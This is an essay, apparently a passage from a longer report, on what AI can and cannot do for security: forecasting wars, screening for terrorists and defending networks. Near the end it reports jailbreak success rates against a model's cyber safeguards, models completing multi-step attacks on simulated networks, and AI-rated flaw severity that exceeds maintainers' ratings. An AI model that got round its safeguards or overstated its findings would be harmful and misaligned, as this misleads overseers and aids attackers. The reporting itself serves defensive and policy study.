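| 101–1,000 | 13 | 40 of 50 | 4% |
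| 1,001–4,000 | 10 | 50 of 50 | 1.3% |
| 4,001–10,000 | 0 | 50 of 50 | 0.5% |

If the violent squares are evenly spread within each band, this model has an AUC of 0.93 and an average precision of 0.27, the same as von der Maase's. Its ranking is impressive, with no violence in the bottom 6,000 squares. But a government that sent mediators to the top 100 squares would send them to 73 where no violence was coming, and would miss 23 of the 50 where people were about to die. To catch 40 of the 50, it would have to cover 1,000 squares and accept 24 false alarms for each correct one.

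AUC hides this because it gives credit for every peaceful square that ranks below a violent one, and there are thousands of obviously peaceful squares in the Sahara. Anybody selling a warning system will be tempted to quote the 0.93. (Predicting which individuals will become terrorists is harder still, since they are far rarer than violent districts.)

### Why the start of a war is the hard part

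The squares at the top of such a list tend to be places where people are already fighting. This helps an aid agency decide where to send food, but it is much less useful for preventing war, which depends on predicting *onset*, the start of violence in a place that had been at peace.

A forecasting method can score well overall and still fail to predict any new wars. Suppose ten of 100 countries are at war. Next year nine of those wars continue, one ends, and one of the 90 peaceful countries goes to war. The "no change" rule gets 98 countries right and identifies nine of next year's ten wars, so its accuracy is 98% and its sensitivity and precision are both 90%. But it misses the only new war, and it will always miss new wars because it predicts that every peaceful country will stay at peace.

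Wars are harder to forecast in countries without recent violence. A country that has recently had a war is at high risk of another, and a forecaster needs little other information to identify that risk. Without recent violence, the strongest predictor is missing, and outbreaks are so rare that a model has few examples to learn from. In *The Hard Problem of Prediction for Conflict Prevention* (2022), the economists Hannes Mueller and Christopher Rauh used news coverage to forecast these cases. They had a computer sort more than four million newspaper articles into topics, and estimated risk from changes in the mix of topics. News coverage can reflect rising tension before anyone has been killed, and they found that it improved forecasts in the hard cases, though these remained difficult.

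Most other information changes too slowly to show when a war will start. Poverty or mountainous terrain, for example, can keep a country at risk for decades. Mittermaier and colleagues found that their own model, like others, was better at predicting where people would die than when. In one grid square in Cameroon, near the Nigerian border, the model put the chance of any deaths below 1%, but a significant number of people died. In another square, close to active fighting, it predicted violence that did not occur.

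Even a good forecast of a war's onset may not look like a warning. Tensions can persist for years before fighting starts, so the most likely number of deaths in any given month is zero, right up to the outbreak. This is why Hegre and colleagues wanted probabilities. A model could correctly raise its estimate of a country's risk thirtyfold, from 0.1% to 3%, and about 97 in 100 such warnings would still be false alarms.

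### The largest wars

The wars that a security AI would most need to prevent are also the ones with the fewest precedents. In *Trends and Fluctuations in the Severity of Interstate Wars* (2018), the computer scientist Aaron Clauset studied 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003. He found that the sizes of the larger wars fit a *power law*, a pattern in which there is no typical size and enormous cases are rare but not freakishly so. For wars with at least 7,061 battle deaths, the pattern is approximately:

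share of wars with at least *x* deaths = (*x* ÷ 7,061)^−0.53

About 30% of the wars that exceed a given death toll also exceed ten times that toll. Out of 100 wars that kill more than 7,000 people, roughly 30 would kill more than 70,000 and 9 more than 700,000. Two or three would kill more than 7 million, which is more than 100 times as many as most of the wars would kill.

With a distribution like this, the average death toll of past wars is a poor guide to future ones, because a single new war can kill more people than all the others combined. In *On the Statistical Properties and Tail Risk of Violent Conflicts* (2016), Pasquale Cirillo and Nassim Nicholas Taleb analyzed 2,000 years of history, capping a war's possible death toll at the world's population. They estimated that the true average for very large wars is considerably higher than the recorded average.

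Heavy tails also affect the tests of forecasting models. In the Munich team's results for 2018 to 2023, the correlation between the model's CRPS, a measure of forecast error, and the number of deaths was 0.99998. The model's score each year therefore depended almost entirely on how many people died. In 2021, every method, including the one that always predicts zero, had an average squared error between 81,843 and 81,845. They had all missed the same extreme violence, and that error was so large that everything else they got right or wrong barely affected their scores.

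A power law describes the sizes of wars as a group, and someone who knows who is fighting can better estimate how deadly a particular war could become. A war between nuclear powers, for example, would threaten more lives than a skirmish between two small armies. But someone can know how bad a war could become without knowing whether it will start or escalate. In many large wars, leaders initially expected the fighting to be short.

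Clauset also calculated that the relative peace since 1945 would have to last another 100 to 140 years before anyone could statistically distinguish it from chance. Even so, nuclear deterrence, trade or international institutions may well have made large wars less likely, but there have been too few wars to prove it.

### What language models add

Systems like VIEWS work from tables of numbers. Large language models, the technology behind AI chatbots, can also read speeches, local news and expert analysis, and can answer questions that nobody has built a dataset for. They have improved quickly at forecasting. *A Dynamic Benchmark of AI Forecasting Capabilities* (2024) introduced ForecastBench, which tests models and people on questions about future events, so no model can have already read the answers. The questions come from prediction markets, forecasting sites and regularly updated statistics,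 including counts of conflict events.

Expert human forecasters clearly beat the best model in the first results, but by October 2025 the gap was smaller. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the benchmark, measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the probability given and the outcome. Lower is better, and always answering 50% would score 0.25. Superforecasters, people with an outstanding record of prediction, scored 0.081, and GPT-4.5, the best model then listed, scored 0.101. The institute projected that models would match superforecasters around the end of 2026.

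AI systems that search for news and combine several forecasts have done better than models used on their own. Metaculus, a forecasting website, holds a seasonal cup in which hundreds of people predict events over the following months. A system from the British start-up Mantic came eighth in the summer of 2025, and an AI has since won one of these cups. These results show that machines can forecast world affairs, but they are weaker evidence that an AI could foresee wars. A cup has a limited number of questions, so luck affects who comes first, and the combined forecast of all Metaculus users is usually harder to beat than any one winner.

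Tournament questions also make forecasting easier, because somebody has already noticed the danger and reduced it to a yes-or-no question, such as whether one country will attack another before March. A security AI would have to pick out that pair of countries from thousands of others, most of which nobody is asking about. Tournaments on a wide range of topics contain few outbreaks of war in peaceful places, so an AI could win a tournament while being poor at predicting them.

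Direct tests on conflict are less developed. In *Do LLMs Know Conflict?*, Nemkova and colleagues (2025) asked language models to predict trends in violence and numbers of deaths in the Horn of Africa and the Middle East from 2020 to 2024, both from memory and with recent news and conflict data. They found that the extra material helped. But some of those events may have been in the models' training data, in which case the results partly reflect recall. Entering a model in the VIEWS challenge under the same rules as everyone else would provide much better evidence.

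### The 70 per cent claim for Raven Sentry

Advocates of military AI sometimes cite Raven Sentry, a system for warning of insurgent attacks. American forces in Afghanistan developed it in 2019 and 2020, as they withdrew troops and lost sources of intelligence. Thomas Spahr, an army officer, describes the project in *Raven Sentry: Employing AI for Indications and Warnings in Afghanistan* (2024). The system combined records of past attacks with unclassified information such as weather, news reports and commercial satellite images. By October 2020 it had reached about 70% accuracy. The Americans shut it down when they left in August 2021.

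"Accuracy" is a misleading word for the 70% figure. According to *How America built an AI tool to predict Taliban attacks* (*The Economist*, 2024), when the system rated an attack as highly likely, one followed about 70% of the time. If so, the figure is the system's precision, the share of its warnings that were correct. It doesn't measure how many attacks came without a warning. A system that gave ten warnings a year and was right about seven would have the same 70% precision whether there had been eight attacks or 800.

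The value of the 70% figure also depends on how often attacks happened anyway. If insurgents attacked the places on Raven Sentry's list in 10% of the periods it covered, random warnings would be right 10% of the time, and the system was seven times better. At 60%, it was hardly better than guessing. Spahr instead compares it with human analysts, who performed about as well but worked much more slowly. That is valuable to a commander with too few analysts, and it may be the best argument for such systems.

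Raven Sentry forecast attacks in an insurgency that was already nearly two decades old, so it had a long record of earlier attacks to learn from. Its success, however large, is not evidence that an AI could predict the outbreak of a war.

### What a more intelligent system could improve

A more capable AI could certainly find patterns that present models miss. It could read every local newspaper in every language, connect small, related reports, and revise its forecasts hourly. Nobody knows how much this would improve accuracy. The narrow margins in the VIEWS challenge suggest that better analysis of the same public data helps only a little, but the entrants used little of the text that language models can read.

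Some of the uncertainty comes from missing data. Journalists cannot reach every village, governments falsify statistics, and detailed economic figures often arrive too late to be useful. Mittermaier and colleagues suggest that part of what looks like chance in conflict may be a lack of information, such as leaders' motives. However intelligent an AI was, it would need access to private conversations and military communications to learn these. Much better forecasts may therefore require much more surveillance, even if the AI is only supposed to forecast. Leaders under surveillance would also have good reason to hide or fake their plans.

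Other uncertainty would remain even with perfect surveillance. A president who has not decided whether to invade has no plan to discover, and the decision may depend on an illness, a rival's speech or a shot that misses. The best possible forecast of such an event might be 15%, and no amount of computing power would turn it into a yes or a no. (Even a confident and correct forecast may prevent nothing if nobody acts on it.)

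It would also be very hard to check the AI's forecasts of the largest wars. The great powers have avoided all-out war with one another for about 80 years. If the true risk had been 0.1% a year, the chance of avoiding such a war for that long would have been about 92%. At 1% a year it would have been about 45%, and at 2% about 20%. The record is compatible with all three, so two AIs could give estimates that differed by a factor of twenty and nobody could tell from it which was right. People would have to base their trust in an AI's forecasts of the largest wars on its success with smaller ones, which may start for different reasons.

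## Why screening for terrorists produces mostly false alarms

Very few people in any population ever plan a terrorist attack, so an AI that screened everybody would flag mostly harmless people, even if it rarely made mistakes. Security agencies have tried to get round this problem since the attacks of 11 September 2001. Some of their methods work well, but mainly against plotters with links to somebody the authorities already suspect.

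### The screening calculation

In a hypothetical country of 100 million people, 1,000 are plotting attacks, and an AI screens everyone. Its sensitivity is 99%, so it misses ten of the plotters, and its false-positive rate is 0.1%, so it wrongly flags one in every 1,000 harmless people.

| | Plotters | Others | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 990 | 99,999 | 100,989 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 99,899,001 | 99,899,011 |
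| Total | 1,000 | 99,999,000 | 100,000,000 |

The precision is 990 ÷ 100,989, or about 1%. For each plotter it finds, the AI flags about 101 people who are not plotters. Even if it had perfect sensitivity and found the last ten plotters, the precision would still be about 1%. If there were only 100 plotters in the country, the precision would drop to about 0.1%.

The false-positive rate is what has to improve. For half of the alarms to be real, the AI can wrongly flag only as many people as it rightly flags, which is 990:

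false-positive rate = 990 ÷ 99,999,000 ≈ 0.00001, or about 1 in 100,000

That false-alarm rate is a hundred times lower than the rate of the AI in the example. For nine in ten alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to be about 1 in 900,000.

A precision of 1% can still be useful. If an officer spent 20 hours quietly checking each name, the whole list would take about two million hours, or roughly 1,200 officers working for a year. Many governments would fund that work to find 990 plotters. If the police instead arrested everyone on the list, they would lock up 100,000 innocent people. Screening is therefore easiest to justify as a first sift, with people doing most of the work afterwards. Even then, someone would have to build a test this accurate and show that it works.

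### Too few plots to learn from

Jonas and Harper (2006), in *Effective Counterterrorism and the Limited Role of Predictive Data Mining*, argue that nobody can find terrorists through *pattern-based* analysis, which searches everybody's records for signs of a crime in preparation. Jeff Jonas was a chief scientist at IBM, and Jim Harper worked at the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. They don't object to *subject-based* analysis, which follows links from a known suspect.

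Banks can detect card fraud from patterns because they have thousands of known frauds to learn from every year. Jonas and Harper write that major terrorist attacks happen once or twice in several years, and that each differs from the last in its planning and execution. Even retailers, with millions of customers to study, typically find that over 90% of the people they pick out as likely buyers don't buy. Retailers accept this because a wasted leaflet costs about a dollar.

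Flagging anyone who behaves unusually would avoid the need for examples. But most unusual behaviour is innocent, and a careful terrorist will try to look ordinary, so Jonas and Harper think this could do worse than searching at random.

Jonas and Harper also describe a list drawn up soon after the September 2001 attacks by Hank Asher, the owner of a data company called Seisint. Asher searched American records for people with certain characteristics, including ethnicity and religion, and found 1,200 names. Five belonged to hijackers. Jonas and Harper emphasise that more than 99% of the names were false alarms, but one hijacker in every 240 names is still vastly better than chance, since there were only 19 hijackers in a country of nearly 300 million. The more serious weakness is that Asher already knew who had carried out the attacks and how, so he could choose characteristics that fit them,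 which nobody can do for the next attack.

A committee of the US National Research Council reached a similar conclusion two years later in *Protecting Individual Privacy in the Struggle Against Terrorists* (2008), calling automated terrorist identification "neither feasible as an objective nor desirable as a goal". The committee reasoned that many more harmless activities than terrorist ones are likely to produce unusual patterns in the data, so false leads would exhaust the investigators. It also noted that people who track terrorists rarely have *ground truth*, meaning reliable knowledge of who is a terrorist, against which to check a system's results. A bank can correct its model because customers soon report cards blocked by mistake, but an agency that clears a plotter may not discover its error until the attack, and it may never discover that someone it watched for years was harmless.

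The committee suggested testing a system by hiding the records of past terrorists, such as the September 2001 hijackers, in a large database and checking whether the system finds them. It considered this a minimum requirement, since a system that finds old plots may not recognise a new kind. The committee was less dismissive than Jonas and Harper of patterns that analysts have good reason to suspect. Searching for the preparations behind an earlier attack might uncover a plot that copies it, as long as investigators treat a match only as a reason to look further.

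Taipale (2007) defended predictive tools before the US Senate, partly in reply to Jonas and Harper. He argued that counter-terrorism needs them and that safeguards, such as tamper-proof records of who searched for what, could control them. When senators at the same hearings asked whether data mining had prevented any attacks, Harper (2007) answered that secrecy made it hard to know which programmes used it, let alone whether it worked.

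### What the SKYNET slides show

A leaked presentation, NSA's *SKYNET* (2012), describes one such programme, in which analysts at the US National Security Agency searched for al-Qaeda couriers among about 55 million mobile phones in Pakistan. They started with seven phones that they believed belonged to couriers. They measured 80 features of how each phone's owner called and travelled, then looked for people who behaved like the owners of those seven.

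To test the method, the analysts hid one courier's phone at a time, trained a model to tell the other six from a sample of 100,000 random phones, and checked how highly it ranked the hidden one. At a threshold that missed half the couriers, the model wrongly flagged 0.18% of other phones. They then added training examples from intelligence reports containing the word "courier", and the false-alarm rate fell to 0.008%.

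Both rates are small, but they apply to 55 million phones. Popular Science's *Can The NSA's Machines Recognize A Terrorist?* calculates that 0.18% of that total is about 99,000 phones. The lower rate, 0.008%, still gives 4,400. Nobody knows how many couriers there were, but if there were 100, the better model would have found 50 of them among some 4,450 flagged phones, a precision of about 1%. For half of the flags to be correct, Pakistan would have needed 8,800 couriers.

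The analysts had another reason for optimism, because 21 of the 500 highest-scoring phones were already NSA targets, whereas a random 500 would have included fewer than one. The model was clearly better than chance at finding targets, but a targeted phone doesn't necessarily belong to a courier, and the slides don't establish who owned the other 479. One of the highest scorers was Ahmad Zaidan, Al Jazeera's bureau chief in Islamabad, whom the slides label a member of al-Qaeda. A reporter who travels to meet militants may well use a phone much as their couriers do.

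*The NSA's SKYNET program may be killing thousands of innocent people* (Porup, 2016) reports that the data scientist Patrick Ball called the method "ridiculously optimistic". Privacy International's *NSA SKYNET may have killed thousands of innocent people* attributes his objection to a flaw in how the agency trained the model. Seven phones are too few for a reliable test. If a model finds four of seven, its true sensitivity could plausibly be anywhere from about 20% to 90%, even if the seven are typical of all couriers. These seven all belonged to couriers for al-Qaeda's senior leaders, so the model may have learned the habits of one network. The extra examples were also biased. The analysts kept only phones with "interesting" travel patterns, so they were partly teaching the model their own idea of how a courier travels.

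The slides describe an experiment and contain no evidence that anybody died because of a score, so they do not support the headlines about thousands of deaths. SC Magazine's *Is an NSA algorithm really killing thousands of innocent people* reports that Ball himself considered the type of model a good one. It is unclear whether the agency improved the system after 2012 or abandoned it.

### Predictive policing

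Police forces have tried prediction on more common crimes, where outsiders can check the results. In March 2013 the Chicago police drew up a list of 426 people at high risk of involvement in gun violence. For each person, the model counted how many people arrested with them, or with one of their co-arrestees, had later been killed. Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood evaluated the scheme for the RAND Corporation, a research institute, in *Predictions put into practice* (2016).

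Over the following year, 405 people were murdered in Chicago, and three of them were on the list. People on the list were 233 times as likely to be killed as the average resident, yet more than 99% of them were not killed. Saunders and colleagues compared them with similar people who were not on the list and found no difference in their chances of being shot or killed. But the listed people were nearly three times as likely to be arrested for a shooting. That estimate is shaky because only nine of them were arrested, but Chicago officers told the researchers that after a shooting they looked for suspects on this list of people in danger.

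The scheme was also a poor test of prevention, because commanders received almost no guidance on what to do with the names. The developers later claimed that 29% of the top 400 people on an improved version became involved in gun violence within 18 months. Saunders and colleagues did not check that claim. Part of the rise must come from counting more kinds of event, because on the original list 0.7% of people were killed within a year but 6.8% were shot or arrested for a shooting. A vendor could raise the reported precision of a terrorist screen in the same way, by counting "extremists" instead of people who plan attacks.

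Software that predicts where crimes will happen has done no better in at least one town. The Markup's *Predictive Policing Software Terrible At Predicting Crimes* (2023) compared 23,631 predictions by a company called Geolitica with crime reports from Plainfield, New Jersey. Fewer than 100 matched, a success rate below half a percent. Victims report less than half of all crimes, so the true rate was probably somewhat higher. But the software made about 80 predictions a day in a town that never had more than 22 reported crimes in a day, so most predictions were bound to be wrong.

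### What agencies are buying now

These failures have not ended official interest in prediction. According to Reason's *Minority Report* (2026), the FBI office that runs the American terrorist watch list asked companies in March 2026 for AI tools that included "predictive modeling". The list has nearly two million names. Even if 200 of those people were planning attacks, that would be only one in 10,000. Reason points out that the Boston Marathon bombers and the gunman who attacked the Pulse nightclub in Florida had all been on watch lists at some point, and that did not stop them. (It also reports that the office is turning its attention to domestic dissent, and China's use of predictive policing in Xinjiang shows how far a government can take this.)

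Britain is setting up a national centre for AI in policing. *Police.AI*, a commentary from the London defence think tank RUSI, describes tools ranging from facial recognition to predictive analytics, and a planned merger that would bring counter-terrorism police into a new national force. Much of the promised benefit comes from faster searching. The Ukrainian news site 24 Канал reports in *Камери, алгоритми й поліція* that, according to the British government, AI cut the time needed to review 800 hours of video in a kidnapping case to about three hours in an early trial. The detectives in that case already had a crime to investigate, so the trial did not test whether AI can identify future criminals.

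There seems to be no public evaluation from 2025 or 2026 of how often counter-terrorism tools are right about individuals. Agencies may have secret evidence that the tools work, but outsiders who can't see it have no more reason to believe that than Harper's senators had in 2007.

### What a second test adds

A defender of screening can fairly object that nobody would act on one test alone. Suppose the imaginary country's agency gives everyone flagged by the AI a second test, which catches 90% of plotters and wrongly flags 1% of others. This test would catch 891 of the 990 plotters and wrongly flag about 1,000 of the 99,999 others, raising the share of flagged people who are plotters from 1% to 47%. After a third, equally accurate test, about 99% of the people still flagged would be plotters.

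This works only if the tests make their mistakes independently. Suppose that a fifth of the harmless people flagged by the AI are aid workers, journalists and others whose travels look suspicious for innocent reasons, and that every later test misreads them too. The results are then very different:

| Stage | Plotters still flagged | Others, if errors are independent | Precision | Others, if a fifth always look guilty | Precision |
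|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The AI alone | 990 | 99,999 | 1% | 99,999 | 1% |
| After a second test | 891 | 1,000 | 47% | 20,800 | 4.1% |
| After a third test | 802 | 10 | 99% | 20,008 | 3.9% |

When the tests share errors, the third test slightly lowers precision. It wrongly clears another 89 plotters but removes few others, because nearly all the harmless people still on the list are those whom every test wrongly flags.

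Two algorithms that use the same phone records will share many of their errors. An analyst who sees the AI's score before studying the file will also repeat many of the AI's errors. A tip from an informant inside a group is much closer to an independent test, because the informant's mistakes have little to do with phone data. But an agency is unlikely to have informants who know anything about most of the 100,000 people on the AI's list.

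### Starting from known suspects

Jonas and Harper propose starting instead with people whom investigators already have reason to suspect. Suppose detectives start from 100 suspects and examine the 5,000 people closest to them, 100 of whom are plotters. The same AI would now flag 99 plotters and about five others, a precision of 95%. Precision is higher because plotters are 2,000 times more common among the people examined, even though the AI is no more accurate than before.

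Jonas and Harper's main example is the September 2001 attacks. The CIA had known of two of the hijackers, Nawaf al-Hazmi and Khalid al-Mihdhar, since a meeting of terrorists in Kuala Lumpur in January 2000. The FBI began to look for them only in late August 2001, and gave the job to one agent who had never handled a counter-terrorism lead. Al-Hazmi was in the San Diego telephone directory. Several other hijackers had shared homes, addresses or a payment card with one of the two men. Jonas and Harper admit that this is easy to see in hindsight, but the official commission on the attacks concluded that following the available leads might have derailed the plot.

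AI can help with this kind of work. Interpol's *Counter-terrorism operation leverages artificial intelligence to identify 126 terrorism suspects* (2026) describes a five-day operation in June, in which officers extracted 108,076 images of faces from material that jihadist groups had published. AI tools removed duplicates and poor images, leaving 6,362 to run through a facial recognition system, and trained officers checked the output. They have identified 126 suspects so far. A face in a propaganda video is weak evidence of a crime, but it is a far better starting point for an investigation than a name picked at random.

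However, this approach finds only people with links to known suspects. In the example, 900 of the country's 1,000 plotters are outside the circle of 5,000, so the detectives never examine them. Somebody who plans an attack alone, after reading about it online, may have no suspicious contacts. Population-wide screening is meant to find such people, but they leave the fewest clues.

### How much surveillance better data would need

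More information about each person could in principle reduce the false alarms. The odds that a random person in the imaginary country is a plotter are 1 to 99,999, so the evidence has to multiply those odds by about 100,000 to make guilt as likely as innocence.

Suppose an agency relies on ordinary records such as phone calls, bank transfers, journeys and purchases, and that each type reveals a warning sign that is three times as common among plotters as among others. Each sign multiplies the odds that someone is a plotter by three. Ten independent signs multiply them by about 59,000, which is not quite enough, and eleven by about 177,000. The agency would therefore need eleven types of record on each of 100 million people, or 1.1 billion sets of records, all but 11,000 of them about people who were planning nothing. In practice it would need more, because few plotters would show every sign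 and many signs would overlap. For example, someone who often travels abroad will also tend to make foreign calls and payments.

Governments already collect data of this kind. In March 2026 the FBI's director told senators that the bureau buys people's location histories from commercial brokers, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Pre-Crime AI Plan Would Mine Ordinary Citizen Data To Flag Threats*. Computer Weekly's *Inside police plans to share intelligence and crime data across the UK* (2026) reports that British police plan to share far more intelligence between forces and are developing tools with the American company Palantir to analyse mobile phone data.

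More data also brings more errors. An agency that combines databases will sometimes merge the records of two people with similar names, and the National Research Council's committee warned that such mistakes could be common even when each database is good. Collecting more records about harmless people also doesn't provide more examples of terrorists, and nobody can know that a sign is three times as common among plotters without studying enough plotters.

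### Plotters who adapt

Terrorists, unlike diseases, can learn how they are being screened for and change their behavior to avoid detection. If half of the 1,000 plotters learn what the AI looks for and cut their chance of being flagged from 99% to 10%, it will find 545 plotters instead of 990. It will still flag 99,999 other people, who don't know they need to behave differently, so the share of flagged people who are plotters will fall by nearly half.

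A group can also learn to evade a screen without knowing how it works. It sends its members on harmless journeys, sees whom the authorities stop, and assigns the attack to a member who always gets through. Even if a screen consistently flags 99% of terrorists, a group of 100 has a 63% chance of including at least one it misses. Random searches are a useful defence because a member who has passed ten times may be stopped on the eleventh.

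New technology changes plotters' habits too. *"Tell me how to make a bomb"*, published by ICCT, a research centre in The Hague, opens with the arrest in Montreal of a teenager who allegedly used AI to help plan a school attack. A model trained on older plots would have no examples of this. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, Subrahmanian (2026) expects AI to make planning and recruitment easier for terrorists and give their opponents better tools.

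However, adapting to avoid detection can make attacks harder to carry out. A plotter who gives up phones has to communicate slowly, and one who avoids a familiar method has to try something unproven. The National Research Council's committee counted this as a benefit of searching for known patterns. A screen can have this benefit even if it catches nobody, but its precision doesn't measure it.

### What European law forbids

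Since February 2025, Article 5(1)(d) of the European Union's AI Act has prohibited selling or using an AI system to predict whether a person will commit a crime if the prediction rests solely on profiling or on an assessment of that person's personality traits and characteristics. The ban does not cover AI that supports a human assessment of somebody's involvement in a crime, if that assessment already rests on objective, verifiable facts directly linked to criminal activity.

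The ban comes close to the distinction Jonas and Harper drew. European police may use AI to help investigate a suspect, but not to rank the public by profile alone. Because the ban uses the word "solely", its application to systems that combine a profile with other evidence could be disputed. It does not cover predictions about places.

A much larger gap comes from Article 2(3), which excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whoever operates them. A police force that screened the whole population by profile to find future terrorists would break the law. An intelligence agency could run the same software for national security alone without breaching the Act, though human rights law and national law would still apply. Most proposals for a security AI would give it work that the exclusion covers.

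## What automated defence does against cyber-attacks

The case for handing security to an AI is strongest in computer networks. Cyber-attacks happen every day, so developers have far more examples to learn from than for terrorist plots or new wars. They also often learn quickly whether a defence worked. If an AI blocks a harmless connection, an administrator can usually restore it. Repairing a flaw in a program protects its users from everyone who might have exploited it, so nobody has to predict who will attack.

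That last advantage applies only to repair. Cyber defence also includes detecting intruders already inside a network, and can include striking back at the attackers' own computers. An AI that is excellent at repair could still be unfit for the other two jobs.

### Finding and repairing flaws

A *vulnerability* is a flaw in software that an attacker can use, and a *patch* is a change to the code that removes it. A machine can check much of an AI's work on finding and patching vulnerabilities by running the software, a test that isn't available for forecasts of war. To prove that a flaw exists, the AI supplies an input that makes the program crash or misbehave. To test a patch, it feeds the same input to the repaired program, then runs the program's usual tests to see whether everything else still works.

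DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, relied on such checks in its AI Cyber Challenge. In the August 2025 final, seven teams' systems worked for about 143 hours without human help on open-source software, whose code anyone may read and reuse. Together the systems found 54 of the 63 flaws that the organisers had planted and patched 43, according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). They took 45 minutes on average to submit a patch, and each task cost about $152. They also found 18 real flaws and supplied 11 patches for them. At the semifinal a year earlier, the systems had found 37% of the planted flaws and patched 25%. In a follow-up that ended in March 2026, the finalists found 83 more flaws in real software, as Cybersecurity Dive reports.

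The final's totals combine the work of seven systems, and any one of them would probably have done worse. Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, analysed the logs and found that more than 75% of most teams' patches were correct, but two teams' rates were only 32% and 23%. Crashes explained most of the gap in scores. The winner scored nearly 80% more than the runner-up, largely because its system kept running. Two rivals' performance declined midway, probably after one project filled their disks, and another system ran out of memory and never recovered. An ordinary fault such as a full disk could leave a company badly exposed if it had dismissed its human defenders.

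### The defensive programmes of 2026

In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic started Project Glasswing, which gave about 50 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had kept from the public for fear of misuse. Within weeks they had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of its Firefox browser. Anthropic has also been scanning open-source projects itself and publishes a running count of the results (Anthropic, 2026).

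OpenAI, the developer of GPT-6 Astra, runs a rival programme. OpenAI's *Daybreak* describes how human experts check the models' findings and develop patches before passing them to the people who maintain each open-source project. The UK Government's *When AI Leaves the Lab* describes a smaller, month-long effort in which staff from nine government organisations used leading AI models to scan their own public code.

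| Programme | Possible flaws found | Repairs |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's open-source scans, to 2 November 2026 | 37,966, of which it has reported 5,087 to maintainers | 629 patched |
| OpenAI's open-source work | 1,885 | 661 patches written, 458 accepted by maintainers |
| British government pilot | 407 | All the critical flaws |

Mistaken reports do not explain why Anthropic's scans have led to so few repairs. Outside security firms examined 6,376 of the candidates and judged 94.2% to be real. But a maintainer, often a volunteer, still has to understand each report, write a fix and make sure it breaks nothing. By May some maintainers had asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly. The number of patches rose from 421 in late August to 629 in early November, and at that rate the remaining 4,458 reported flaws would take about four years. (This is a rough figure. Anthropic may have missed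 some patches, and it sent 63% of its reports without an outside check, so some of those flaws may not exist.)

Organisations repair code faster when they own it. In the British pilot, departments could fix their own services without waiting for a volunteer. The pilot spent £13,000 on the models, or about £32 per finding. OpenAI's figures suggest that supplying a tested patch with the report also helps, though they are hard to compare with Anthropic's because the two companies' experts worked on different projects and counted different things.

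Nearly all these numbers come from the organisations that ran the programmes. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) compared Anthropic's claims with its public ledger after about five months. The ledger listed 202 repaired flaws, while the headline count was 421. Claude rated 91.5% of the findings as serious, but the maintainers who rated the same flaws agreed about only 51.3%. Garrity works for a company that sells information about vulnerabilities, but anyone can check the ledger. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) complained that Anthropic withheld the details and expected people to trust it. Anthropic does publish a coded fingerprint of each finding in the ledger, which will let outsiders confirm later that it has not altered the report, but they can't use the fingerprint to judge how serious the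 flaw is.

In these programmes the AI mostly recommends changes, and people decide which to make. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) wants AI to fix vulnerabilities fully autonomously, but The Record reports that no AI can do this yet. The systems in DARPA's final worked on their own, but they submitted their patches to judges rather than applying them to software in live use, such as in a hospital.

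### The wait between a fix and a safe computer

A patch gives no protection until someone installs it, and hospitals and factories often delay because an update can stop a machine that people depend on. An official quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *#DEFCON* said that health care takes 491 days on average to patch a vulnerability, compared with 60 to 90 days in other sectors.

Slow installation of fixes limits how much a faster AI can help. Suppose maintainers take two weeks to write a fix and a hospital takes another 491 days to install it. If an AI writes the fix in 45 minutes, the hospital is exposed for 491 days instead of 505, a reduction of less than 3%. The published fix also gives attackers a clue to what was wrong. Researchers usually keep a flaw's details secret for about 45 days after a fix appears, which is far too short for such a hospital.

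An AI with authority to install updates everywhere could fix security flaws quickly, but a bad update would spread just as fast. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, and technicians had to restart many of them by hand. Administrators could repair the computers, but airlines cancelled thousands of flights in the meantime. Trying each update on a few machines first would reduce this risk but delay the update for the rest.

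### The same skill in attackers' hands

An AI that can find security flaws for defenders can also find them for attackers. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures models' hacking ability by estimating how long a human expert would need for various hacking tasks, then working out the length of task that a model can complete 80% of the time. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, or growing nearly threefold a year. By February 2026 it had cut its estimate of the doubling time to 4.7 months, or nearly sixfold growth a year. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends.

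AISI also has models attack simulated company networks. A later version of Mythos Preview completed a 32-step attack in six of ten attempts, and a second attack, which no model had finished before, in three of ten. The model started with access to both networks, and nobody was defending them. The results show that an AI can carry out a long attack by itself, but not that it could do so against a well-defended network such as a bank's. Newer models are stronger still. GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of the 226 offensive challenges in Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, compared with 34 for its predecessor.

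AI companies try to preserve the defenders' lead by restricting who can use these skills. According to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026), OpenAI's specialised GPT-5.6-Cyber answered 95% of requests for advanced security work in the company's tests, while the version available to a wider group of approved defenders answered 2%. Such limits also deny help to honest defenders, because a request to test a system's security can look identical to a request to break into it. People can sometimes get around the limits, too. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests designed to trick it into giving forbidden help in tests, so about one in 12 succeeded.

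The lead may also be short. AISI found that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without the developer's permission, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. AISI cautions that open models may not catch up with Mythos Preview as quickly. But even if the lead lasted ten months, an average hospital would not have installed its patches by then.

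Defenders could still gain the advantage in the long run, because developers can scan code before they release it, when no attacker has seen it, and one patch can protect millions of users. Anthropic expects this to make software much safer eventually, after a dangerous period in which people find flaws faster than they fix them. How long that period lasts depends at least as much on maintainers and hospital technicians as on AI.

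### Detecting intruders

Detection is harder to check than repair because it lacks the same easy tests. A large network may record millions of events a day, almost all of them harmless, so even a very accurate detector can produce mostly false alarms, as screening for terrorists does. Intruders also try to look like ordinary users.

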